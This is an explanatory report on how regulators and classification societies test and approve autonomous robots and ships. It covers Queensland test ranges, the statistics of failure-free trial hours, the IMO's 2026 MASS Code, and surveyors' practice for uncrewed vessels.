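An ANCAP protocol specifies the approach speeds, the dummy targets and the scoring, so two competent sites should get similar results from the same car. Devitt, Horne and colleagues (2021) report in *Trust & Safety* that the share of vehicle types sold in Australia with five stars rose from zero in 2002 to 75 percent in 2014. They credit competition among carmakers for ratings, although cars were also becoming safer for other reasons. They doubt that the scheme would transfer easily to autonomous robots, because it was designed for products that change slowly. Someone would have to decide how often to retest a robot whose software changes regularly, and fewer people would be available to retest it if the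 scheme required more expertise.

Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built courses of ramps, stairs and gaps to test emergency-response robots. The standards body ASTM published many of these as test methods, mostly for remote-controlled machines. ASTM F3244, to which NIST staff also contributed, is closer to a test of autonomy. It tests whether a driverless factory vehicle can get through a space of stated dimensions. Any site can mark out the same space, so a buyer can compare vehicles tested in different places. But the method sets no minimum performance for vehicles working near people, so a regulator would have to add one.

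### The Queensland pathfinder

Queensland tried to provide both the test sites and the missing methods. Trusted Autonomous Systems, the research centre that published the Australian Code of Practice for vessels, ran a project there called the National Accreditation Support Facility Pathfinder. "Accreditation" in this title mainly means a regulator's approval of a machine. Unmanned Airspace's *Australia's TAS "to develop standards for low-risk detect and avoid procedures"* reproduces the project's four aims:

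- to make it easier to design, test, approve and operate autonomous systems without compromising safety;
- to support and promote Queensland's existing test ranges;
- to attract Australian and foreign companies to test there;
- to investigate, design and help create an independent body that would bridge the gap between industry, operators and regulators.

The code was one of the centre's first projects. In June 2021 the team expected to have a draft by October, according to Spatial Source's *Code of practice for autonomous vehicles* (2021). The centre published the final version in April 2022. It also launched the RAS-Gateway, a website that helps developers work out which permissions they need.

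The pathfinder's project for aircraft came closest to a test method. Australian rules require pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. Nobody can do this for a drone flying beyond its operator's sight, so the operator and the national regulator, the Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA), have to consult other airspace users before each such operation, which takes a lot of work. Revolution Aerospace, a consultancy, was to write a standard for designing and testing equipment that detects and avoids other aircraft in quiet airspace away from airports. A developer would derive safety objectives, turn them into requirements, run simulations and tests, and give CASA the results as a package. The team wanted CASA to accept this process. If CASA had done so, a test range could have sold test results as well as access to its airspace.

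CASA's *Uncrewed aircraft operations* (2025), a discussion paper on research and development flights, does not list the standard among its reference documents. There is also little evidence of the independent body. Queensland Government's *Autonomous and uncrewed systems*, a page last updated in August 2026, promotes the state's test ranges but mentions neither the pathfinder nor a body of this kind. AIDN's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Limited*, an entry in a defence-industry directory, describes the centre as a supplier of technology that lets one person command many robots. The code and the website were still in place after the project's early years, but the centre was unsure how much they were used. It surveyed users, asking among other things whether either had helped them obtain a certificate or other approval.

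### ReefWorks and Cloncurry

Both ranges that the pathfinder was meant to promote were still on the state's list in August 2026. ReefWorks, which AIMS opened near Townsville in 2022, has three test areas at sea. AIMS's *ReefWorks services* describes the inshore area as shallow and murky, Davies Reef as clear with weak currents, and Myrmidon Reef as deeper with stronger currents. Customers can also use a sensor test tank and consult a specialist in regulatory compliance.

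Only the inshore area has AMSA's permit-free status, which covers vessels up to 12 metres long and speeds up to 20 knots. EMAPS, the 5.85-metre vessel that Gibbs & Cox struggled to classify, would fit within both limits. The five-year agreement removed what AIMS called a time-consuming hurdle, and AMSA agreed to it without any standard test for autonomy. However, the permission applies only in that area. A developer whose vessel operated there for a year without fault would still need AMSA's permission to run it elsewhere, and AMSA has not said how much that year would count.

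At a ReefWorks showcase in September 2022, ten vessels completed an obstacle course, avoided collisions and dealt with poor visibility. The organisers used the event to try out their guidance on the collision regulations. AIMS's *Uncrewed boats put to test in Australian first* (2022) mentions no pass mark, minimum passing distance or number of repeat runs. Events like this help to find faults in guidance, but they give an assessor little to compare.

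The Queensland Flight Test Range at Cloncurry, in the state's north-west, opened in December 2020. The defence company QinetiQ runs it, and the state government paid for its first stage. QinetiQ's *Queensland Flight Test Range* (2020) lists a two-kilometre runway, a hangar, a surveillance radar and blocks of airspace that reach up to 30,000 feet and as far as 180 nautical miles from the town. QinetiQ's staff will also write and lodge a customer's safety case, but CASA still decides each application.

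Roots and Welman (2024) write in *UAS Test Ranges* that Australia has no dedicated range for testing civil drones, and that applications to CASA can significantly delay development. They presumably mean that no range yet offers civil developers routine access, since they use Cloncurry as their example of how to set up such a range. Their summary gives no figures for the delay, and both work for QinetiQ, which sells range time.

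CASA accepts part of the complaint, conceding that repeated assessments may not suit projects in which engineers change the aircraft often. But one of the main examples comes from a licensing rule that has little to do with test methods and that a standard for testing autonomy would not change. For drones of 25 to 150 kilograms, CASA licenses a pilot to fly a specific model, so a change in the prototype's design or weight can mean another application, another fee and sometimes another flight test.

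CASA generally supports exempting pilots of drones above 150 kilograms from the licence, because it has few standards for licensing these pilots and considers it risky for its own staff to conduct a flight test on an aircraft still in development. It relies instead on a risk assessment of the flights.

### What 540 hours can show

Even a developer with unlimited access to a range would face a statistical problem. If a machine fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour, the probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). Setting this probability to 5 percent and solving for λ gives the highest rate that is still plausible after a run without failures, which is ln(20)/n, or almost exactly 3/n. A machine with a higher rate would have failed at least once in more than 95 percent of such trials.

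If a team ran RangerBot for its full six hours on every day of a 90-day permit, which is more than either reef team could have managed, it would collect 540 hours. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3/540, or one failure in 180 hours. A robot that never failed during the trial could therefore still fail about once a month at six hours a day. A single failure during the trial would raise the bound to about one in 114 hours.

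Stricter targets soon become impractical to demonstrate by testing. Showing a rate below one failure in 10,000 hours takes 30,000 hours without a failure, or nearly 14 years of testing under consecutive permits. Showing that a machine's safety functions meet the top grade would take 30 million hours without a failure. Engineers normally establish that grade by calculation from component data.

Ten identical robots would collect hours ten times as fast, but only if their software stayed the same. The reef teams wanted trials so that they could improve their software, and a strict assessor would restart the count of hours after each significant change. The formula also holds only if the trial resembles later service. Thousands of hours on other missions would not have exposed the bug that sent one device towards China. Someone must also define what counts as a failure, and developers have a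 reason to prefer a narrow definition. The formula counts a lost survey and a collision with a diver as one failure each.

### Combining trials with other evidence

No regulator could wait for 30,000 hours of trials for every small robot, so the case for approval has to include other evidence.

Operating limits are the simplest addition. Suppose the robot is confined to an area where people are close enough to be hurt during only one hour in a thousand. If failures are no more likely when people are near, the bound on dangerous failures falls from one in 180 hours to one in 180,000. This reduction depends on the one-in-a-thousand figure being correct and on the robot staying inside the area. A standard would have to specify how the operator should establish both.

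A developer who simulates 100,000 hours without a failure can use the same formula to get a bound of about one failure in 33,000 hours. This bound applies only to the simulated sea. If the programmers left out fishing line, the bound doesn't cover failures caused by it. Devitt and colleagues ask how developers can bridge the gap between simulators and the real world, and note that the most realistic simulators take so much computing power that a mixture of detailed and simple ones may be needed. A rule could require developers to run a sample of missions both in the simulator and at sea, and give credit for simulated hours only where the two results agree within a stated margin. Without such a rule, one assessor may accept all 100,000 hours and another may ignore them.

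Design evidence, such as an analysis of possible faults or a mathematical proof about part of the program, affects how confident an assessor is, before the trial, that a robot is good. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, combines that confidence with the trial result. Suppose that a robot is either good, failing on average once in 10,000 hours, or poor, failing once in 500. A good robot has a 95 percent chance of running for 540 hours without a failure, and a poor one has a 34 percent chance. If the design evidence had made an assessor 90 percent confident that the robot was good, a failure-free trial would leave about a 4 percent chance that it was poor. An assessor who gave the design evidence little weight and started at 50 percent would put that chance at about 26 percent, so the two might reach opposite decisions after the same trial.

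Research on what assessors want has mostly listed types of evidence without establishing how much each should count. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop in Manchester in September 2024 with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including those for workplace safety, nuclear power, shipping and aviation. The participants wanted simulation and physical tests, first in restricted surroundings and then more widely. They also wanted a safety case that starts early in the design, evidence in proportion to the complexity of the robot's task, and proof that the safety system is independent of the AI. A group that discussed railway inspection robots said that the lack of established standards or benchmarks complicates approval. The organisers anonymised the answers, so a developer cannot tell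 which body wanted what, and the paper gives no method for comparing hours of simulation with hours of physical testing.

The University of York's *How to achieve safe, trusted, and resilient autonomous systems* (2022) describes safety case patterns as templates for arguing from a particular type of test result to a stated degree of confidence that the system is safe. A pattern makes the reasoning visible, so an assessor can challenge a particular step, but someone still has to justify the level of confidence.

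CASA already uses a graded method for complex drone flights. It combines the risk to people on the ground with the risk to other aircraft and assigns the operation to one of six levels. At higher levels, the applicant's safeguards must be more effective and better proven. Applicants therefore know roughly how demanding the assessment will be. Aircraft that prevent a pilot from intervening at any stage of the flight still have their safety cases reviewed individually.

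### Proposals for a network of test sites

Some people in the industry want governments to accredit networks of test sites, so that a developer could produce evidence once and use it everywhere. The Knudsen Industrial Strategy Fellowship's *Accelerating Real-World Autonomy to Secure Global Market Leadership* proposes this for the United States. Accredited sites would share scenarios, instruments and data formats, and NIST would host a registry of digital safety cases. Regulators would set performance thresholds, and a system that met them would automatically qualify for wider use. The memo argues that American developers now waste money repeating similar demonstrations at private, federal and university sites, but it gives no estimate of the cost. Its author is a product manager at Applied Intuition, which develops autonomous systems and tools for evaluating them.

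The best recent figures on accreditation come from established kinds of testing. *Accreditation Matters* (NATA, 2026) summarises a study that NATA commissioned from the University of Technology Sydney. The researchers estimate that NATA's accreditation is worth A$488 million to A$712 million a year to Australia. They also list duplication and compliance costs as illustrative risks of having no trusted system, but do not quantify them. Some of the 165 organisations they surveyed said that administration and validation requirements had limited or harmed innovation. The case studies cover organisations in fields such as pathology and water testing, where laboratories have long had agreed methods.

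An autonomy testing network would first have to write its test methods. Queensland already has several test sites, including MILTECS, which the defence firm EPE set up for standardised testing of field robots, according to Research Career's *Robot exam site set up*. Accrediting these sites now would confirm only that their staff can run their existing tests. For a developer's results to count elsewhere, AMSA, CASA and the other regulators would also have to agree on which tests they accept and what score is good enough.

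## The international safety code for crewless cargo ships

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships, known as the MASS Code. It covers cargo ships and took effect on 1 July 2026, but it is voluntary. Governments agreed on the documents an applicant should submit for approval, the form of the certificates, and who commands a ship with nobody aboard. They did not agree on how well a machine has to perform, which the flag state (the country where the owner registers the ship) still decides.

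### From review to code

IMO's main safety treaty is SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea. Like other IMO rules, it assumes that a minimum number of people are aboard to do certain jobs. In 2018 three IMO committees began reviewing how the treaties they oversee could apply to autonomous ships, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026).

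Governments chose to supplement the existing treaties rather than rewrite each one. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* covers autonomous and remote operation only where the existing rules do not do so adequately. Governments made it voluntary at first so that they could try it before making it binding.

### Approvals before the code

Owners could seek approval without waiting for the code. SOLAS lets a flag state accept an alternative to a prescribed arrangement if it is at least as effective. This is called an equivalence decision. The flag state may also exempt a ship with novel features from some requirements. To obtain an equivalence decision, the owner identifies each rule that the ship cannot meet literally, explains the rule's purpose, and shows that the alternative serves that purpose at least as well. IMO already had general guidelines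 for these decisions, and in 2019 it added interim guidelines for trials of autonomous ships. Neither set of guidelines defined a passing standard for software, so each flag state had to work one out with the applicant.

Several governments ran trials in the meantime. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, Japan told the May 2026 session about a project with four ships and two remote operations centres, and Russia reported on autonomous ships under its flag. Australia relied mainly on exemptions, as with the reef robots.

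The best-known ship of this period is the *Yara Birkeland*, a Norwegian electric container ship built to carry fertiliser along a short stretch of coast. In 2017 its owner announced plans to sail it with a crew in 2018, by remote control in 2019 and autonomously from 2020. The shipyard delivered the ship in November 2020. It entered commercial service with a crew in spring 2022, beginning a trial of about two years that was meant to lead to certification for autonomous operation. This arrangement let Norway allow the ship to trade and leave the harder decision, on autonomous operation, until it had data. The project was already about two years late when the ship left the yard, so the lack of an international code can explain only part of the delay.

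The *Yara Birkeland*'s route lies in Norwegian waters, so it needs permission from only one government. A ship that trades between countries also depends on the governments whose ports it enters, so an international code could help it more.

### Which ships the code covers

The code applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) or more on international voyages. It excludes high-speed craft, warships and government ships on non-commercial service. RangerBot, CoralAUV and EMAPS are all far too small for the code to cover, although IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller vessels as far as practicable.

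Many of the ships the code covers will have people aboard. The code applies to a ship only if its automation augments or replaces work that the crew would otherwise do. For example, if software takes over collision avoidance on a fully crewed ship, the code applies to that function. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice-president of the classification society ABS, describes a similar change of emphasis in the industry, from ships with nobody aboard to supervised and remotely supported ones.

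The code applies only when the flag state considers compliance with the other rules impracticable or insufficient, a condition that applicants may overlook. Two flag states could therefore disagree about whether the same ship needs a MASS certificate.

### Goals, requirements and expected performances

Part II of the code covers matters common to all these ships, such as certificates, the approval process, risk assessment, software and staffing. Part III has nine chapters on particular functions, from navigation to machinery. Each chapter states a goal and the functional requirements a ship has to meet to achieve it. Most also include expected performances, which describe in more detail what meeting a requirement involves.

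These layers work well in the chapter on fire, where the goal is effective fire-safety systems. One functional requirement is a means of detecting, confirming and locating a fire. The expected performances add that detection and confirmation should be independent of each other and that a second alarm should sound if nobody acknowledges the first, both of which an assessor can test.

The chapters on connectivity, on machinery, and on anchoring, towing and mooring are less specific and contain no expected performances. The connectivity chapter calls for a link good enough for safe operation and lists bandwidth and delay among the factors to consider, but gives no figure for either.

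### Stating the operating conditions

An applicant has to define an operational envelope, which sets out the ship's capabilities and limits, covering the geographic area, weather, traffic, connectivity, and the division of work between people and software. Each autonomous system also has an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it works as intended. The code separates the two because one system can fail without endangering the ship.

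Suppose a ship navigates by camera and radar, and fog takes the cameras outside their design domain. If the ship can still proceed safely by radar at a lower speed, it remains inside its envelope but is in a "degraded state" under the code. If it cannot, it should enter a fallback state that the applicant defined in advance, such as anchoring or holding position, and alert its crew or remote operators. If that fails, a contingency plan applies.

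Like a humanoid robot that falls when it loses power, a ship has no way of stopping that is safe everywhere. It cannot anchor in mid-ocean, and if it holds its position in a busy channel, other ships have to avoid it. The code therefore calls for more than one independent fallback state where the risk assessment shows a need, and none of them should create an "intolerable risk". It defines this as a risk that is neither negligible nor tolerable, which does not help an assessor decide which risks are intolerable.

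### The master and the remote operations centre

Every ship has a human master, who is responsible for it at all times and should have the means to intervene. If anyone is aboard, the master should be aboard too. Otherwise, the master may work from a remote operations centre, a site away from the ship where people can run some or all of its functions. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any moment.

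The navigation system should not use a voyage plan until the master has approved it. The master also remains responsible for helping people in distress, which is demanding when nobody is aboard. The ship's rescue equipment has to work without a crew, and survivors need somewhere safe to stay and a way to talk to the remote operations centre.

The IMO set no limit on how many ships one master or operator may handle. It noted only that the flag state may need to review its assumptions if a centre whose operators are approved to control one ship takes on a second.

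STCW, the international convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, requires the officer in charge of the watch to be on the bridge or in a directly associated location, such as the chartroom. The MASS Code lets a flag state treat a remote operations centre as such a location, so the officer could keep watch from an office hundreds of miles inland. One delegation objected that nobody yet had enough experience of remote centres to decide this, but the provision stayed in.

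Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, finds that the code contradicts itself by defining autonomy as operation without human intervention while also requiring human oversight and control. Friedman therefore doubts that a completely autonomous function could exist under it. This is less of a problem than it seems while a ship is in contact with the shore, because software can steer while a person supervises, but it is more serious when the link fails. Remote operators should "always be able and prepared" to take over, but they cannot do so without a connection. The ship then has to enter its fallback state by itself, and the safety of everyone nearby depends on software that nobody can override.

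### Certificates for the ship and the centre

A ship that passes its initial survey receives a MASS Safety Certificate in addition to its ordinary SOLAS certificates. The flag state, or an organisation it authorises, issues the certificate. An attached record lists the ship's operating limits, the division of tasks between people and software, the rules the ship deviates from, and the remote centres that may operate it. Surveyors return every year and may also have to return after a software update that could affect a system's compatibility, security or stability. These extra surveys partly address the problem of software that changes after approval.

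The centre also needs certificates from the flag states of the ships it operates, according to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a briefing from another classification society. A centre that ran five ships under three flags would need five certificates and five documents on minimum staffing, and all three flag states would have to approve its plan for dividing up the watches. If one flag state withdrew a certificate, it should review the others it had issued to that centre, but the code does not require it to warn the other two states.

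Provisional certificates allow a ship to start work during testing, for a period and in an area that the flag state specifies. They resemble the 90-day permits that the Australian regulator gave the reef robots, except that the applicant first proposes the testing arrangements in a plan that the flag state approves. This helps because both sides know beforehand what evidence the trial should produce.

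The paperwork for approval has changed more than its legal basis. SOLAS remains binding. When a ship meets a SOLAS requirement by following the code, the flag state records any resulting exemption or equivalent arrangement on the SOLAS certificate. Until the code becomes mandatory, approval will still depend on decisions about individual ships.

### Keeping a lookout, from goal to evidence

The duty to keep a lookout comes from the collision regulations, which an autonomous ship must still follow, and from the "situational awareness" part of the code's navigation chapter. The code has no separate chapter on keeping a lookout.

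| Level | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Goal | Safe navigation |
| Functional requirement | The navigation system maintains "adequate situational awareness" |
| Expected performances | The system continuously monitors all the information needed for safe navigation, analyses it, predicts what will happen next, and makes the results available as necessary |

Suppose an owner wants to replace the human lookout on a container ship with cameras, microphones, radar and software that recognises other vessels. The application would go through five steps, some of which may overlap:

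1. **Preliminary design.** The owner submits a concept of operations with the limits on visibility, waves and traffic. An early risk assessment picks out the main dangers, such as failing to see a small wooden boat that shows up poorly on radar.
2. **Preliminary approval.** The owner submits a full risk assessment and a summary of who or what keeps the lookout in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions. A further document lists each departure from existing rules and justifies it. The owner also proposes a test plan, which has to cover faulty inputs, equipment failures and conditions at the edge of the system's limits.
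3. **Testing.** The owner tests the components and the whole system, usually with some simulation. Simulation should not replace full-scale tests.
4. **Final approval.** The owner links each test report to the plan, summarises why the system is equivalent to what the rules require, and proposes what surveyors should check in future.
5. **Operation.** The ship keeps its logged data for at least 30 days. If a change to the equipment or its use alters the concept of operations, the owner repeats the relevant part of the risk assessment.

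An applicant who followed these steps would know much more about what to submit than the reef teams did. The owner could also rely on existing IMO rules for the radar. But no rule specifies how far away the cameras should detect a wooden boat, in what light, or how often they may miss it, so the owner and the flag state have to agree on these criteria.

The general benchmark is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, but the code gives no figure for how often a human lookout misses a small boat. In its guidance on traffic limits, IMO gives the example of no more than "X" ships within six nautical miles and leaves the applicant to supply the number.

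The choice of figure has a large effect on the cost of testing. Suppose one flag state wants 95 percent confidence that the system misses fewer than one small boat in 100, and another wants the same confidence for one in 1,000. Both would be following the code, but by the same reasoning as for failure-free hours, an owner under the first flag needs about 300 encounters in a row without a miss, and an owner under the second needs about 3,000.

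### How consistent the decisions are likely to be

The code creates consistent expectations about procedure, none of which were settled internationally before 2026. An engineer in Korea and an official in Panama can now use the same definitions, follow the same steps and fill in the same certificates. They can also agree that the ship needs a master and that remote operators should be qualified to at least the level STCW requires.

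Expectations about the result are much less consistent. Besides setting the criteria, the flag state may accept a different approval process or waive chapters of Part III that it considers irrelevant to the ship. The definitions could also lead an owner and a surveyor to interpret the same test result differently. The chapter on operating conditions treats reduced performance inside the envelope as a degraded state, while the chapter on system design uses "fallback state" for a system that continues at a reduced level after a failure.

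These differences would show up when a ship changes flag. Its MASS certificate lapses, and the new flag state should issue its own only when fully satisfied that the ship complies. Ordinary safety certificates lapse too, but to replace those, the new flag state can check much of the ship against figures in the treaty. For lookout software, it might have to review the evidence again.

Coastal states can add their own requirements. IMO urges governments to help these ships operate if they are satisfied that the ships comply with the code and with any additional measures needed in their waters. During the May 2026 session, one government restated its right to regulate the ships' entry. According to Friedman, a state might have grounds to refuse a ship whose sensors gather information about the coast, even unintentionally, because the ship might lose its right of innocent passage, which lets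 foreign ships cross a country's territorial waters.

By December 2026 the code had been in effect for five months, too short a time for a useful comparison of flag states' decisions.

### Goal-based or prescriptive

The committee describes the first two parts of the code as prescriptive and only Part III as goal-based. But the prescriptive parts mostly set procedures and responsibilities, and they contain few numbers, such as the 30-day minimum for keeping data. The argument about goal-based rules therefore applies to most of what an assessor has to decide.

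Supporters of the goal-based approach argue that technology is changing too fast for fixed requirements. A rule written in 2026 that specified camera resolution might exclude a better thermal sensor in 2028, or approve a system with poor recognition software because its camera met the requirement. Several delegations warned against creating barriers where technology and operating experience are still developing. More fundamentally, governments had little data for setting a threshold, and a number without evidence behind it could have given assessors false confidence.

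The main complaint is that this leaves the acceptance criteria to each flag state. Shipowners can often choose their flag, so a strict register may lose business to a lenient one. Flag states also differ in expertise. Some delegations pointed out in the committee's discussion that many developing countries lack the technical staff and institutions to oversee these ships. If nobody there can assess an application, such a country might refuse a sound one or accept the applicant's own criteria.

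IMO has reduced this problem for the structure of bulk carriers and oil tankers while still setting goals. Classification societies write detailed rules to meet the goals, and IMO's auditors check those rules. Auditors found ten failures to conform at the Indonesian classification society, Biro Klasifikasi Indonesia, and the committee confirmed in May 2026 that the society had corrected them. Classification societies also have rules for autonomous ships, but the MASS Code does not set up a comparable audit of those rules. Such an audit would also be harder to carry out, because engineers have far more experience with hull stresses than with lookout software.

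The complaint fairly describes the present text, but a prescriptive code would not necessarily have been better in 2026. A shared test method would be a more modest improvement. If every applicant had to measure how well its system detects the same small boat at the same distances, flag states could compare results and reuse each other's evidence, even if they still set different pass marks.

### The experience-building phase and the timetable

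IMO plans to collect the missing data in what it calls an experience-building phase. Governments and companies will report how they have applied the code, and IMO will use the reports to find provisions that need to change. The committee agreed in May 2026 to establish the phase, but its working group ran out of time to design it.

South Korea proposed three stages, modelled on a similar exercise for the treaty on ships' ballast water. Japan wanted a standard feedback form. One Sea, an industry association, asked for standardised data and strict deadlines. Other delegations worried about the burden of reporting, especially on developing countries. The committee left the framework, the reporting template and the specifications for a data repository to its December 2026 session. By 5 December, IMO had published no outcome from that session.

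Press accounts have given different dates for a mandatory code, mainly because the plan has changed. In 2022 the committee intended to have one in force on 1 January 2028 (Cain and Orford, *Slow Steaming to a Mandatory International MASS Code*, 2022). According to IACS (2026), the international association of classification societies, a later road map moved that date to 2032. The voluntary code was also delayed.

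| Plan as of | Adoption of the voluntary code | Mandatory code in force |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Second half of 2024 | 1 January 2028 |
| 2024 | 2025 | 2032 |
| May 2026 | Done | 1 January 2032 |

The current plan in IMO (2026) still includes 2028, but now as the year for developing the mandatory code. The committee expects to adopt the code by 1 July 2030 so that it can enter into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called this unrealistic and suggested 2036. The committee kept 2030 as the target for adoption but accepted that it might have to revisit the date.

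The schedule leaves little time to gather experience. Even if the committee agreed on a framework in December 2026, governments would have about a year before 2028 to collect data from a small number of ships. DNV notes that IMO may adopt the mandatory code before the experience-building phase is complete. Some delegations argued in May that the quality of the rules should take priority over the 2030 target. If the committee keeps to the target and receives few reports, it will have to choose between setting thresholds with little evidence and making the present wording binding, which would still leave the thresholds to each flag state.

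## What surveyors check on uncrewed vessels

The MASS Code applies only to ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, and many uncrewed vessels are far smaller, including boats that map the seabed, inspect offshore structures or hunt for mines. Classification societies and the British government have written their own texts for these smaller vessels, listing the documents a surveyor should request and the tests to attend. Most of these texts leave the people working on each project to decide what the software must do to pass. Surveyors have often responded by checking that a person can stop the vessel, which is easier than judging whether its software will make good decisions.

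### Which craft a surveyor sees

In Britain the smallest craft need no surveyor. *MGN 705 (M) Amendment 1 Remotely operated unmanned vessels (ROUVs)* (2026), from the British regulator, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, explains an exemption for remotely operated vessels from 2.5 metres to just under 4.5 metres long. The owner sends the agency a signed self-declaration instead of obtaining a certificate. The vessel must be unable to exceed 6 knots, and an operator must supervise it constantly. The owner must also list the hazards and make each risk "as low as reasonably practicable". The exemption runs until the end of 2027.

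A larger craft, up to 24 metres, needs either a case-by-case assessment or a certificate under the workboat code. EMAPS, the Australian vessel that Gibbs & Cox took through the Australian Code of Practice, would be too long and too fast for the British exemption, so an assessor would have to examine it.

### From a goal to a list of tests

Lloyd's Register's *LR Code for Unmanned Marine Systems* (2017) sets a goal for each of eight areas, including structure, fire, navigation and the control system, and lists performance requirements under each goal. For example, the control system has to respond in a "timely, accurate and predictable manner". The builder chooses how to meet each requirement, using existing rules and standards or, where there are none, a risk assessment. At the start, the builder submits a verification plan that justifies these choices and explains how to check them.

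The surveyor first needs a concept of operations that gives the boat's speed, endurance, sea conditions, level of autonomy and means of recovery. The builder also submits construction plans, design calculations, software certificates, the results of software tests and cyber-security audits, and a plan for future surveys. In *Safety of Autonomous Shipping* (2022), James, Chaplow and Palmer, who work for Lloyd's Register, write that a surprising number of projects had no clear concept of operations. Holding workshops to write one sometimes reduced the later work. For instance, a small, slow, supervised craft may not need rigorous steering checks if it cannot endanger anyone and a crew can quickly recover it.

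The assessor next does a failure analysis, asking how the failure of each system would affect people aboard, people and objects nearby, the environment, the boat's ability to do its job, and its survival. The answers determine a level of integrity, which is high if the consequences would be unacceptable, medium if they would be acceptable with some mitigation, and low if they would be acceptable without it. A draft table in the code sets the amount of checking for each level.

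| Stage | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Lloyd's Register appraises the plans | Lloyd's Register reviews the plans | The designer declares compliance |
| Major components | An independent inspector issues or validates the statement of compliance | An independent quality department or third party does so | The manufacturer declares compliance |
| Trials | Against specified performance criteria | In normal working conditions | In normal working conditions |
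| Later changes | Lloyd's Register approves the details, and a surveyor attends the work and trials | Lloyd's Register reviews the details, and a surveyor attends the work and trials | The owner records the details for review |

The choice of level matters because if the surveyor rates the boat's navigation system as medium, it may pass its trials without ever operating in fog. Yet Rajabally and Wylie, of the engineering consultancy BMT, point out in *Maritime Autonomy and Safety at Sea* that the code gives no specific criteria for choosing between levels. James and colleagues concede that the process can be subjective and has led to "some interesting discussions with regulators".

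Nobody can give a reliable failure rate for much of the software. DNV has developed a method for the European Maritime Safety Agency that does not need one. According to Rajabally and Wylie, it starts from the worst foreseeable outcome of an unsafe action, such as a collision, then ranks the independent measures that could prevent that outcome. The assessor derives the risk from the severity of the outcome and the strength of those measures. A device that stops the boat whatever the cause of the fault ranks above one that catches a single known bug. An assessor can therefore reach a decision without inventing a probability, though ranking the measures also takes judgement.

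The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) sets out the tests in more detail in its *Requirements for Autonomous and Remote Control Functions* (2024). The builder tests the individual systems, then tests them together before installation and repeats the integration tests aboard. Further tests cover the whole function and, separately, the remote control station. A fault in how the radar and the steering software exchange data should therefore show up before the boat leaves the factory, but a fault caused by spray on a camera may not appear until the boat is at sea.

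This sequence does not suit software changes well. The Lloyd's Register table treats replacing an engine and updating a program alike. Read literally, it would require a builder who updates high-integrity navigation software every week to obtain approval and run trials with a surveyor each time. A workable rule would have to separate updates that could change the boat's behaviour from those that could not, which software engineers often find hard to predict.

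### What Lloyd's Register found in the software

James and colleagues describe applying the code to several craft under 24 metres. They spent less effort on hulls and engines than on controls and sensors. Much of the software had grown out of laboratory experiments, with patches added as problems appeared, and some developers had written the requirements after building the software. Operator manuals were among the more useful pieces of evidence. Some collision-avoidance programs lacked input from skilled navigators.

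The testing also had gaps. Developers might have run the software only in good weather with sensors in good condition, and such tests would reveal little about how it performs with an old camera in rain. Several builders had installed duplicate computers as a safeguard, but if both run the same program, they can fail at the same time for the same reason. The Lloyd's Register team preferred different kinds of backup, such as an independent emergency stop.

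Most of the craft had a remote operator or constant supervision, so the team could avoid some of the harder questions about autonomy. In most of its reviews, the safety case relied on a person having independent ways to take control of the vessel or stop it. This is a sensible way to approve a survey boat within reach of a support ship. It provides much less evidence about whether a vessel can avoid other ships by itself for a week, and a buyer could easily mistake the certificate for a judgement on the vessel's autonomy.

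In 2022 the team said that builders could not use machine learning in safety-critical systems because Lloyd's Register had no formal process for verifying it. A builder might run into this problem without noticing if a camera's recognition software used machine learning but the main control program did not.

### Surveyors' competence

This experience partly supports the Australian finding that surveyors generally lack the skills to assess software, but little has been published on how classification societies train them. The biographies in James and colleagues' paper describe careers in naval architecture, ship and equipment surveys, and submarine engineering. The three may well have had help from software specialists, and the faults they report suggest that someone on the team knew what to look for. The paper gives no figures on how many surveyors can assess software.

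Kei reports that the skills of people aboard ships have fallen behind the technology, and that the industry has no common benchmark for evaluating autonomous navigation. The lack of a benchmark affects surveyors directly. Training can teach them to read a test report, but they would still lack a pass mark and a method for verifying machine learning.

Britain has given more attention to operators. *MGN 703* provides information on the training and competence of people who remotely control uncrewed workboats, for use until a formal route to certification exists. The workboat code also partly guards against a surveyor's inexperience, because the certifying authority must be satisfied with the owner's evidence about the control link and the regulator must then approve it.

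### Approval in principle, class and periodic surveys

A developer often wants a classification society's opinion before paying for a finished vessel. The society can review the concept and grant approval in principle, which means it sees no major obstacle to the design. If the developer builds the vessel, the society checks the detailed plans, construction and trials, and may then admit it to class. A class notation is a label on the certificate that records compliance with a particular set of rules. Surveyors return periodically, and the vessel keeps the notation only if it still complies.

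In November 2026 the Singaporean company ST Engineering announced that DNV had granted approval in principle to AUTONOMAST, a kit that converts crewed vessels to uncrewed ones. *ST Engineering's AUTONOMAST Secures DNV Approval in Principle* (Ozberk, 2026) reports that the assessment covered navigation, remote supervision, fault management and fallback behaviour. The assessment confirmed that the design was feasible and found no significant technical barrier to building it. Ozberk cautions against treating the approval in principle as approval to operate on every vessel and mission.

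The later stages matter for this kit because its approval covers only the design of the autonomy system. A 15-metre patrol boat and a vehicle ferry that both carried it would stop and turn very differently, so someone would still have to check the installed sensors, steering response and fallback on each one. Naval News reported in 2024 that the company's uncrewed vessels had run for more than 10,000 hours in the Singapore Strait. That experience is useful, but an assessor cannot calculate a failure rate from it without a count of failures and software changes.

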